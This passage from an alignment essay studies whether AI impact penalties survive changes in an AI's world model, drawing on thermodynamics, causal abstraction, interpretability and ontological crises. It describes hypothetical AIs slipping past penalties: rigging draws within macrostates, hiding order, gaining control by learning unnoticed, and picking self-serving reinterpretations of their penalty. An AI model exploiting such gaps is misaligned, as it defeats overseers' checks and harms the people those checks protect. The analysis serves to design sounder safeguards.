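Wallace distinguishes two kinds of demon. The first lowers a system's entropy as defined by some coarse-graining, and such demons are fairly easy to find. The agent with the membranes is one for an observer who cannot tell the isotopes of chlorine apart. The second would run forever on the heat of the surrounding air, and Wallace argues that it cannot exist, however fine its control.

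The limit comes from the demon's memory. To sort molecules, it has to record something about each of them, and its memory eventually fills up. Clearing the memory means passing its entropy on to something else, which at temperature T takes energy equal to T times that entropy. Suppose a demon unmixes the two moles of gas and stores one bit for each molecule. Clearing those bits at room temperature takes at least 3.5 kilojoules, which is as much work as the separated gases can do, so the demon gains no net work.

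This energy requirement offers little protection against an AI that will use the energy. A two-kilowatt kettle uses 3.5 kilojoules in under two seconds. Real equipment needs far more energy than the theoretical minimum, but an AI rarely has to sort every molecule in a room to do harm, and may need to place only a few.

### Choosing inside a macrostate

An AI may need to make only a few choices to decide an outcome without changing any listed variable. Suppose a lottery machine draws six balls from a drum of 49 numbered balls, and the listed variables are the number of balls, the speed of the drum and the temperature of the room. An AI with fine enough control could position the balls so that a chosen six come out, while every listed variable stays the same. There are 13,983,816 equally likely draws, so selecting one takes about 24 bits of information, as much as the answers to 24 yes-or-no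 questions.

The macrostate "balls mixed in the drum" normally predicts a fair draw because nobody chooses the microstate. Only about one in 14 million arrangements of the balls leads to any given draw, so a machine that mixes them blindly almost never produces the draw a cheat would want. Wallace describes a coarse-graining that assumes nobody chooses the microstate. It keeps the probability of each macrostate and spreads it evenly over the microstates inside. A penalty calculated that way is reliable for agents that can't choose the microstate, but can be completely wrong for one that can.

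Designers could add the winning numbers to the list and calculate the penalty at the time of the draw. The penalty would then reflect the AI's choice, because one result would go from almost impossible to certain. But the AI could look for something else that the list doesn't cover, and any such list leaves out a great deal. Even twenty billion yes-or-no questions, all about Shalizi and Moore's cubic centimetre of argon, would settle only about one in every 33 billion of the bits that specify its microstate.

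Almost all of those bits matter to no one. Rearranging argon atoms, for example, harms nobody. The danger is in small arrangements that carry meaning or set off something larger. An AI could rewrite every patient's record in a hospital without changing the number of files, the electricity bill or the temperature of the server room. It could also decide which of a town's residents hold the keys to the waterworks without changing the town's population, average income or crime rate.

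Physicists have produced hidden order of this kind in the laboratory. In the spin-echo experiment, which Wallace discusses, a collection of atomic spins seems to relax into equilibrium, but the spins return to their starting arrangement when the experimenters apply the original operation in reverse. Before the reversal, ordinary large-scale measurements cannot distinguish this sample from one that has truly relaxed. An AI that prepared a sample with hidden order instead of a truly relaxed one would have no impact on those measurements until it chose to bring the order back.

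One response is to look for signs of optimisation without asking which variables it affects. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested comparing the shapes of the two probability distributions. They expected probability to be spread over many outcomes if the AI is off or has a low impact, and concentrated on a few if a powerful AI is pursuing its goal.

This cannot work if shape means the total spread over the world's microstates. Wallace notes that the laws governing an isolated system conserve this spread, called the Gibbs entropy. The lottery AI only moves the uncertainty about the balls into its own memory, as Maxwell's demon does, so a careful AI and a reckless one both leave the world's total unchanged. The spread over macrostates can change, but if we measure that instead, the AI can again make its choices inside the macrostates. Armstrong and Levinstein admitted that an AI might produce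 a distribution that looked like the baseline by formal measures and was still highly optimised.

Another response is for designers to update the list of macrostates whenever the AI gains a new ability. The lottery AI's list would then include the positions of the balls. This applies Wallace's reasoning about entropy, which holds that there is no fact about which of two entropies is correct, and that the right choice depends on what the agent can control.

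Refining the macrostates to match the agent's abilities eventually brings back the first problem. Wallace's limiting case is an agent that can carry out any operation physics allows. The only coarse-graining that suits this agent smooths out nothing, so every microstate is its own macrostate and the penalty saturates. A saturated penalty either paralyses the agent or stops distinguishing between its plans, but a fixed list of macrostates gives a capable agent too much freedom.

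Between these extremes, designers could refine the macrostates only where a new operation affects something on the original list, as partition refinement does when someone adds an action to the model. Membranes for chlorine would split no cells unless separating chlorine led to something people cared about, while centrifuges for uranium would split several. The model would have to include the new operation before the AI uses it, but an AI may discover an operation before its designers do.

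### Stopping the agent before it gains such control

Armstrong and Levinstein would reply that their list only has to be good enough to detect an AI before it becomes this powerful. An AI has to build laboratories, buy equipment and hire people before it can control matter in fine detail, and that should show up in a long list of prices, shipments and power readings.

Thermodynamics supports this reply for large projects. An AI would need a vast amount of usable energy to rearrange a whole city atom by atom, and however skilled it was, it could not draw that energy from the surrounding air without using up some other resource. Variables that track fuel, sunlight and electricity therefore stay informative however fine the AI's control becomes. This is an advantage over variables such as the total amount of uranium, which become less informative when someone invents a centrifuge.

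The reply is weaker when people give the AI the control. A company whose researchers need DNA might connect its AI to a machine that makes DNA to order. The AI can then choose every base in a sequence, without having built anything or changed any listed variable to get this ability. A harmless order and a dangerous one may differ by a few bases that have no effect on the machine's power use or the weight of the parcel.

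Gradual growth in control is another problem if the baseline is inaction from now on. Suppose an AI can reach fine control in a thousand steps, each of which adds a penalty of 0.001 and raises its task score by slightly more than that. It will take every step. The problem is smaller with Armstrong and Levinstein's own baseline, in which nobody ever switched the AI on, because the comparison then covers the whole sequence.

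An AI that gains power purely by learning is the hardest case to catch. The breakfast cook has no laboratory and no unusual strength. It can serve apricots or biscuits before and after it learns to forecast elections, but it can use that choice to control who governs only after it has learned. In a chaotic system, the same growth that ruins forecasts also amplifies small pushes. If differences double every 1.5 days, the effect of a push grows a thousandfold in 15 days, so an agent that can predict that effect can use a small push to get a large result.

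Vonich and Hakim's experiment gives an idea of what such steering would involve. Their method searches for the starting conditions from which GraphCast reproduces a chosen sequence of weather. They chose the weather of 2020, but the same search could use a storm hitting a particular city as its target, and it would list the changes someone would have to make. For now this is far from a usable weapon. The changes they found were spread across the planet and on average strengthened air circulation over the tropics, which no small push could do. Most of the benefit also disappeared in a second model.

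An AI that improved on this would leave few traces in the variables on Armstrong and Levinstein's list. Learning takes electricity and computer time, but the list leaves out the AI's own electricity consumption, which would be too small to notice in the county's total. So the penalty may detect an AI that builds a factory but miss one that stays on the same computer and learns what its ordinary actions will do.

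## Macrovariables as causes

A side effect is something an action causes, but a variable can predict an event without causing it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, yet an AI that pushes the needle down does not cause one. If designers built a penalty that treated the needle as a cause of storms, pushing it would count as a large impact. Closed macrostates give correct forecasts for a fixed list of actions, but they do not show which variables the actions work through. To find that out, designers need macrovariables whose effects they can predict when someone sets them to a new value.

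### Models of interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables, an equation for each one, and probabilities for outside influences that the model does not explain. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. The room is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes in. Each of these has a probability of 0.5, so the room is light with probability 0.875. Removing the first bulb, the intervention do(B₁ = 0), lowers this probability to 0.75, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. If the penalty is the change in this probability, it is 0.125 for removing one bulb and 0.375 for removing two.

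Intervening differs from observing. Someone who sees that the room is dark can conclude that both bulbs are off, but filling the room with black smoke makes it dark without changing the bulbs or revealing anything about them.

Rubenstein and colleagues also gave each model a list of allowed interventions. In their example, the room has no curtains and nobody can reach the light switch, so people can only remove bulbs.

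### Two routes to the same forecast

Causal abstraction relates a fine model F to a simpler macro-model M through two maps. The first, τ, sends each state of F to a state of M, so it is a coarse-graining. The second, ω, sends each intervention on F to an intervention on M. The condition is that for every allowed intervention i,

τ( P_F[do(i)] ) = P_M[do(ω(i))]

Here P_F[do(i)] is the probability distribution over F's states after the intervention, and applying τ adds up the probabilities of the fine states that belong to each macrostate. Suppose someone heats a tank of gas. We could forecast the result by working out the new motion of every molecule and then calculating the temperature and pressure, or by translating "heat the tank" into a change of temperature and using the gas law. The condition holds if both methods give the same answer.

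Rubenstein and colleagues called M an exact transformation of F when ω also meets two requirements. Every intervention on M must correspond to at least one on F, so that it describes something a person could do. And if one intervention on F extends another, as removing both bulbs extends removing one, ω must preserve that order. Together these requirements guarantee that doing nothing in F corresponds to doing nothing in M. An impact penalty needs this guarantee because its baseline is often inaction.

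They proved that averages can serve as macrovariables in a linear model if every small cause has the same total effect. Suppose a house has two heaters. Each kilowatt from the first warms the bedroom by 3 degrees and the kitchen by 1, while each kilowatt from the second warms both rooms by 2. A kilowatt from either heater therefore adds 4 degrees in total and raises the average temperature by 2 degrees. A macro-model that contains only total power and average temperature then satisfies the condition.

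*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) objects that exact transformations can connect unrelated models. If doing nothing is the only allowed intervention and each model has one certain outcome, mapping one outcome to the other is enough for an exact transformation.

Another of their examples works like a switch and a lamp. In the first model the switch controls the lamp, and in the second the two are unconnected. Suppose the only intervention allowed in the first model is to set the switch, and the only one allowed in the second is to set the switch and lamp separately, either both on or both off. The two models agree under these interventions, so each is an exact transformation of the other, even though only the first has a causal link between switch and lamp.

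Beckers and Halpern therefore required the two models to agree whatever the probabilities of the outside influences. They also derived ω from τ, so that nobody can choose ω to hide a difference. An intervention on F corresponds to one on M only if τ maps the states that the first leaves possible onto exactly the states that the second leaves possible. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that the objection about probabilities does not apply to its own framework, which imposes consistency independently of those probabilities.

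Their strictest version is constructive abstraction, which divides the fine variables into separate groups, possibly leaving some out, and builds each macrovariable from one group. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as perhaps the paradigmatic form of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that satisfy the next strictest version but have no such grouping.

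### Why the penalty stays the same

Suppose designers define a penalty on M as the distance D between the forecast after an action j and the forecast if the AI does nothing:

R_M(j) = D( P_M[do(j)], P_M[do nothing] )

The AI later adopts the finer model F. To calculate the same penalty for an action i, it makes both forecasts in F and applies τ to each:

R_F(i) = D( τ(P_F[do(i)]), τ(P_F[do nothing]) )

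By the commuting condition, the first forecast equals P_M[do(ω(i))] and the second equals P_M[do nothing]. Substituting them gives

R_F(i) = R_M(ω(i))

So every action that ω can translate has the same numerical penalty in both models, and the scaling factor μ needs no adjustment. The derivation works for total variation distance, for Armstrong and Levinstein's largest difference, and for any other D that depends only on the two forecasts.

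Suppose the heaters in the house would use 4 kilowatts in total if the AI did nothing, and the AI raises this to 6. The average temperature goes from 8 to 12 degrees above the outdoor level, so a penalty on the change in the average is 4. In the finer model, the AI could run the first heater at 5 kilowatts and the second at 1, which warms the bedroom by 17 degrees and the kitchen by 7, or run them at 1 and 5, which warms the rooms by 13 and 11. The average is 12 and the penalty is 4 in both cases. If someone minds whether the bedroom is 13 or 17 degrees above the outdoor level, the designers chose the wrong macrovariable, and the penalty will be the same for both temperatures however stable it is.

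Matching probabilities are not enough for penalties that compare the two worlds outcome by outcome under the same chance events. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition covers these penalties too, because it also maps the outside influences and requires the two models to agree for each setting of those influences.

The derivation assumes that M's forecasts were already right, so it shows that a penalty stays the same when the world is described in finer detail, but not when the forecasts improve. If the AI learns to forecast elections, its new model no longer abstracts to the old macro-model, which gave Alice a 0.5 chance of winning after either breakfast. The new model may abstract to a corrected macro-model with the same variables, but the penalties will be different.

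Finer control is a problem because it adds actions that ω cannot translate. Beckers and Halpern described a vote with 99 voters in three groups and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The macro-model contains the advertisements, the total vote of each group and the winner. ω can translate running an advertisement, but not changing the third voter's vote, because the group's total still depends on its other members. The modellers can leave that intervention off the allowed list, but an AI could still bribe the voter.

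Some real changes can even translate into doing nothing in the macro-model. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the fine variables are an object's speed, height and mass, and the macrovariables are its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so the derived ω maps that intervention to doing nothing. Yet doubling an object's mass without changing its speed or height doubles both energies. An AI that used the macro-model to score this action would compute a penalty of zero. Beckers and Halpern restored consistency by disallowing interventions on mass alone, but this again restricts only the model, and the AI could still take the action.

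### Repeated refinements and small errors

An AI may refine its model many times. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact transformations compose. If one exact transformation maps a model of quarks to a model of atoms, and another maps the model of atoms to a model of temperature and pressure, then applying both in turn is an exact transformation from quarks to temperature and pressure. A penalty on temperature and pressure therefore keeps its value when the AI refines its model to atoms and then to quarks, and through any number of further exact refinements.

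The same is true if the AI only re-describes its states invertibly, for example by replacing two temperatures with their sum and difference. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that such changes of variables compose with exact transformations, so an existing abstraction carries over to the re-described model.

Few useful macro-models are exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a model that Chalupka and colleagues learned from maps of wind and sea-surface temperature in the equatorial Pacific. One of its macrostates matched El Niño, but the model's predictions were only approximately right.

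Beckers and colleagues measured such errors by comparing the forecasts from the two routes. In their basic version, α is the largest distance between the two forecasts over all allowed interventions and all settings of the outside influences. If α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

They also showed how errors carry over. If M is an exact abstraction of F and someone replaces M with a model whose predictions are within α of M's, the error is at most α. If the fine model is off by up to α instead, the resulting error is at most kα, where k reflects how much τ magnifies differences. Suppose a fine model gives the temperature in each of 1,000 parts of a room, with each figure off by at most 0.01 degrees. Averaging the figures gives an error of at most 0.01 degrees, so k is 1, while summing them can give an error of 10 degrees, so k is 1,000.

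Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argued that when someone abstracts a model repeatedly, the errors of the individual steps should limit the total error. They proved this for their framework of finite causal models.

With total variation distance, merging states never increases an error, so the errors of successive refinements at most add up. If each of ten refinements adds an error of 0.01, each forecast is off by at most 0.1. The penalty compares two forecasts, so it can be off by up to 0.2, and a penalty of 0.4 could become anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Two actions could swap ranks if their penalties differed by less than 0.4.

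These limits apply only to the interventions and conditions used to calculate the error. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) points out that how well an abstraction generalises depends partly on the distribution of outside influences it was learned under. A macro-model learned in ordinary years could have a small error in those years but a large one in a drought.

The worst case can also seem too strict. Someone who sets a room to 70°F could in principle superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the average is 70°F. Beckers and colleagues noted that nobody normally has this in mind, and that a heater with a fan will probably spread the heat evenly. They therefore defined a second measure that weights each way of carrying out an intervention by its probability.

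That is reasonable for a heater, but an AI with fine control can choose the improbable way, so it is safer to base an impact penalty on the worst case.

### Total cholesterol

The commuting condition fails when two ways of making the same change to a macrovariable have different effects. One example is total cholesterol, which medical researchers once considered an important cause of heart disease. As Rubenstein and colleagues recount, diets that raised total cholesterol increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it, so two diets can change the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on that risk.

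Suppose each unit of LDL adds 2 to a person's risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. Raising total cholesterol by 10 then raises the score by 20 if the increase is all LDL and lowers it by 10 if the increase is all HDL. If a third of the increase is LDL and the rest is HDL, the score doesn't change.

In a macro-model with only total cholesterol and risk, all of these are the same intervention, so the model has to give them the same forecast. The best single forecast is +5, which is off by 15 at both extremes. Total cholesterol therefore has no single effect for a penalty to measure.

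An AI could also do harm without changing total cholesterol. If an AI that plans meals for a hospital replaced 10 units of each patient's HDL with 10 units of LDL, the total would stay the same, but each patient's risk score would rise by 30.

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a similar example with probabilities. In its invented population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other.

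| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

About 48% of this population has heart disease. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium would change that to 10% or 80%, depending on the method. Among people whose total is already medium, about 61% have heart disease, because most of them have high LDL. A macro-model fitted to medical records would therefore wrongly forecast 61% for both methods.

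A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. Spirtes and Scheines pointed out that it would show only the effect of the treatment the researchers used, with no sign that another treatment could have had a different effect. They thought the most informative answer was the whole range, from 0.1 to 0.8. A cautious penalty could use the value in that range furthest from the baseline, but only if someone already suspected that total cholesterol was ambiguous.

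The lasting solution is to split the variable into LDL and HDL, which resembles partition refinement. Each unit of LDL then changes the risk score by +2 and each unit of HDL by −1, so a penalty can measure the effect of each.

A sum doesn't always need to be split into its components. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives the general rule that several versions of a treatment can share one variable as long as they lead to the same outcomes. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and a medium total gives a 0.3 chance of it whichever kind of cholesterol is high.

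But HDL also causes another disease in that example, with probability 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. Total cholesterol has a single effect on heart disease but not on the other disease. Whether designers have to split a variable therefore depends on which outcomes they list, and adding an outcome can force a split.

### Maps that fit any model

The stability result takes τ as given. When an AI replaces its world model, someone has to find a new τ. The commuting condition is an obvious test for candidates, but far too many maps can pass it.

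Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes early answers that required only a map between the system's states and the computation's. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that they needed stricter criteria.

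The problem is practical if the AI's world model is a neural network, because designers would have to find a variable such as "vase intact" in its neurons' activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, already run searches like this. They start with a simple algorithm that the network might be using. Then they train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, so that some of those coordinates act as a variable in the algorithm.

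To test the map, they run the network on two inputs and copy those coordinates from the second run into the first. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's resulting output matches the one the algorithm predicts for that swap.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there are no limits on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task passes this test perfectly on any network, given five assumptions:

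- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Each layer's activations are different for every input.
- Each layer has some activations that would produce any given output.
- The network's neurons can be grouped in an order that matches the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest how a map can pass the test by doing the computation that the test attributes to the network. Since the activations identify the input, the map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input. Since every output can be produced by some activations, the map can then select ones that give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map as a form of extreme overfitting.

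They also trained such maps. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With a linear map, accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer for two of the three algorithms they tested, but with a powerful non-linear map it was nearly perfect for these algorithms in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

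In the second task, language models from the Pythia family had to name the recipient in a text where one person gives or says something to another. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with untrained models of every size at 100% accuracy. They could also align it with the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, though less accurately.

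The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. However, one algorithm in the first task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small.

Designers of an impact penalty could therefore find a variable that passes every test for "vase intact" in a model that has learned nothing about vases. The penalty would depend on a quantity that the map constructed, and might stay at zero while the robot broke the vase.

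### Limits on the maps

One reply is to allow only simple maps. In the experiments with Pythia, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and approached 100% only after full training. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed way to do so. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

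*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) then showed that linear maps can find variables that the network does not use. In its thought experiment, a neuron added to a language model records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two and make it look as if gender controlled the verb.

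For example, let g be the new neuron, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. Let n control the verb, with −0.5 for a singular subject and positive values giving a plural verb. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (g + n)/√2 and (g − n)/√2. If we copy the first coordinate from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man and convert back, we get n = +0.5. The verb changes from "is" to "are", although both subjects were singular and the gender neuron has no effect.

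This can also happen when no such neuron has been added. *Parasite Features* reports similar false variables in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, found with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. Agreement under interventions is therefore necessary for a correct map but not sufficient.

Requiring a constructive abstraction does not solve this either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* explains that an exact transformation guarantees agreement under interventions but does not show where the fine model represents each macrovariable. A constructive abstraction does show this, because each macrovariable has its own group of fine variables. But an alignment map re-describes the activations before the grouping, and an unrestricted map can create suitable groups in any network that meets the five assumptions.

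The current theory makes the dependence on such choices explicit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and Geiger and colleagues summarise it for philosophers. In this theory, an intervention can be any operation that turns one causal model into another, provided the set of operations behaves like ordinary interventions. For example, operations on two different variables must give the same result in either order. Any invertible re-description of a model's variables is then an exact transformation for some set of operations, so a system's variables depend partly on which operations one admits.

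Some maps are clearly reasonable. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their outputs are equal only when the inputs x₁ and x₂ match. It takes both neurons to show a match, and the map from the pair to "the inputs match" only has to check whether two numbers are equal.

Designers of an impact penalty could limit the operations to actions an agent can physically take. They would simulate pushing the vase or switching off the lights, and check that "vase intact" changed only in the first case. A map that mixed up the vase with the lighting would fail. This is a stronger test than copying coordinates between runs, since those copies may produce activations that no real situation would. But a sufficiently flexible map could memorise the right answer for every action in the test.

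Designers can check for memorising by testing the map on cases that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the language task on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. They concluded that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis. Geiger and colleagues also argue that questions about computation and representation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

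A map for the vase room should therefore work for rooms, vases and actions that the designers held back for testing. The actions that matter most are harder to test. Designers can use the AI's model to simulate a plan unlike anything people have tried, but they may not know the correct value of "vase intact" afterwards, in which case they can't check the map's output.

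## Translating a penalty from an old model to a new one

When an AI replaces its world model, its penalty still refers to the old model's states, while its plans refer to the new model's. Causal abstraction can test a map between the two sets of states but does not provide the map.

### De Blanc's corridor

In his 2011 paper on ontological crises, de Blanc proposed a way to compute a map from the two models alone. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. Each model consists of a table Tˣ for every action x, with the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a table A, with the probability of each observation in each state.

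The translation map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If the designers defined a score on the old states, the score of a new state is the average of the old scores, weighted by that distribution. De Blanc wanted φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. He also wanted two nearly identical models to have a nearly one-to-one map between them.

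To find such a map, he added a second one from the old states to the new, which he called φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. He then looked for the pair of maps that let each model simulate the other best, an approximate form of bisimulation. For example, the old model can forecast an action's result in the new one by translating the starting state with φ, applying the old table for that action, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹.

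De Blanc measured the error of such a forecast by its Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) ln( p(i) / q(i) )

Here p is the model's own forecast and q is the forecast made through the other model. The divergence is zero if they are equal and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹), summed over the actions x in the brackets

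The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The divergence between two tables is summed over all starting states. The terms in brackets compare transitions, and the others compare observations. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which doesn't fit the dimensions of the tables, but his text describes the version above.

He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting values. It settled on several different maps, and the best was:

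| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The goal survives the translation, because only the new right end maps to the old right end.

### A penalty on distance

Suppose the designers had also penalised the agent for each old cell it moved away from its starting point. Under de Blanc's map, the average old positions of the five new cells are 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. The steps into and out of the middle cell therefore have a penalty of about 0.5 each, and together they add up to the penalty for moving one old cell.

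| Step in the new corridor | De Blanc's map | Same corridor, smaller cells | Longer corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Whole corridor | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The map preserves the order of the cells and the penalty for crossing the whole corridor, so μ needs no adjustment for long trips. But equal steps no longer have equal penalties. An agent could reduce its penalty by doing its moving in the middle of the corridor, even though things there are no less fragile than elsewhere.

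The last two columns show the penalties the designers might have wanted. If the corridor is as long as the agent thought, but the agent had misjudged the size of the cells, each step should have a penalty of 0.75. If the corridor is longer than the agent thought, the penalty should be 1 per step. Neither model records lengths, so comparing the two models can't settle which penalty is right.

The form of the penalty matters too. If the designers had squared the distance at each step, crossing one old cell in a single step would have a penalty of 1, but crossing it in two half-steps would have a total penalty of 0.5, so an agent could halve its penalty because its model had split a cell. If the designers had instead drawn one old position at random for the agent and another for the baseline, and averaged the distance between them, an agent that stood still in the middle cell would have a penalty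 of about 0.5.

The agent also has to forecast with its new model before it translates. From the middle cell, a move to the right always leads to the fourth cell. A forecast through the old model gives the fourth cell a probability of only 36% and the right end 50%. If a vase stood at the right end, the agent would then compute a large penalty for an outcome that its new model rules out. De Blanc observed that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the agent's initial information. That holds for the ends of the corridor, but the middle cell maps back to itself with a probability of only 28%.

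Translating a penalty can distort it even when each state in the new model corresponds to exactly one state in the old model. Suppose the old model records which ten-centimetre section of a shelf a vase stands in, and the new one records its position to the centimetre. If designers carry the old penalty over unchanged, moving the vase from 31 to 39 centimetres has no penalty, but moving it from 39 to 41 has the penalty for a whole section. They could instead apply a tenth of that penalty per centimetre. That would be sensible in the middle of the shelf but wrong at the edge, where one more centimetre could make the vase fall.

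De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it isn't practical for large models. He also assumed that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so the method doesn't yet cover an agent that gets a sharper camera or a new tool. It suits an agent that revises only its model of what causes its observations.

### When translations disagree

De Blanc's method always produces an answer, even for a new state that resembles nothing in the old model. Armstrong has studied how an agent could notice that it is guessing. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he discussed model splintering and his proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, which extends the old concepts to the new model.

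In his formal account, a model consists of features, a set of situations it applies to, and probabilities that connect the features. A new model refines an old one if there is a map q that covers all the old situations, and if the new probabilities, read through q, are at least as good as the old ones. The map q need not apply to every new situation. A refactoring of a penalty R is a penalty R* on the new situations that agrees with R wherever q applies:

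R*(e) = R(q(e))

If q applies to every new situation, this equation determines R* completely. Otherwise, many refactorings agree on the old situations but differ on the rest. The penalty splinters if reasonable refactorings give different values in situations that could occur, or if no reasonable refactoring exists.

Armstrong's gas example shows a refinement that does no damage. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, and treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation also accounts for the space a particular gas's molecules take up. The map q ignores that feature, so every situation in the new model has a counterpart in the old one, and a penalty on changes in pressure has only one refactoring. The penalty's value can still change because the new forecasts are better. If an AI squeezes a mole of carbon dioxide from ten litres into one at 300 kelvin,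 the ideal gas law predicts a rise of about 22 atmospheres, and the van der Waals equation about 20.

He borrowed his other main example from Yudkowsky. A factory handles "rubes" (smooth red cubes containing palladium) and "bleggs" (furry blue eggs containing vanadium). Suppose the designers penalise an AI for each rube it destroys, and its first model identifies rubes by colour. A richer model adds shape, texture and metal. The AI could now count red objects, cubes or objects containing palladium as rubes. The three counts agree as long as these features go together, but a red egg containing vanadium would be included only in the count of red objects.

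New features don't always cause splintering. If some rubes turn out to be reddish purple but are still cubes containing palladium, the AI can easily extend the old penalty to them. Many refactorings also match the old penalty in every old situation but would be unacceptable to everyone. For example, "count every red object except the one on the third shelf" matches the old penalty if that object is new, so an AI that wanted to melt the object could choose this refactoring. Armstrong therefore considers only simple, natural refactorings, but he has no precise definition of "simple" or of how much disagreement counts as splintering.

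A series of small refinements can hide a splintering. Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every blue one is an egg. If the AI first moves to a general model with colour as its only feature, the natural penalty counts red objects. If it then adds shape, the natural penalty still counts red objects. Neither step involved a choice, but comparing the final model directly with the training situations shows that the designers might equally have meant cubes. Unlike exact causal abstractions, natural refactorings can't be applied one after another without this problem. An AI should therefore compare each new model with the one in which the designers wrote the penalty, not only with the previous one.

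Armstrong has also argued that attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well an agent could pursue other goals, splinters in this way. Its formula stays well defined in unfamiliar situations, but the connection between the formula and its purpose of limiting the agent's power and side effects breaks down, much as redness can stop indicating that an object is a cube. An AI that only checked whether its penalty could still be calculated would miss this.

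How often concepts splinter badly is largely an open question. Armstrong told AXRP that it is easy to construct toy examples of both success and failure, and that he regards the question as more experimental than theoretical. Examples from physics may make the problem look easier than it is, because an old concept in physics often has one clear successor, as energy did after relativity. The everyday concept of temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of warmth. If an AI turns on a fan, the air in the room stays at the same temperature but feels cooler, so whether a penalty on temperature changes applies depends on which successor the AI chose.

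### Rescuing the old concept

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for such choices. If something people care about turns out to consist of something else, the new thing takes the old one's place in their utility function. Heat turned out to be disordered motion of particles, so someone who valued warmth should still value it under the new description. By the same rule, a penalty on changes in heat becomes a penalty on changes in that motion.

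The default doesn't settle every case. People use "hot" for both chili peppers and fireplaces, which turn out to be hot for different reasons. Someone also has to decide how much of an old theory to keep. Chemists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose designers of that period had penalised an AI for moving caloric, and the AI then learned there is no such fluid. It could conclude that its penalty is always zero. It could look for the nearest thing to a fluid, perhaps electricity, and avoid moving that. Or it could go back to what people meant before they had the theory, and apply the penalty to heat. Arbital favours this last option when a concept rests on a factual mistake.

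This default is a recommendation about values, and no fact about physics makes an agent follow it. An agent that stopped caring about heat when it adopted the new model would be just as consistent as one that kept caring, so designers would have to build the default in.

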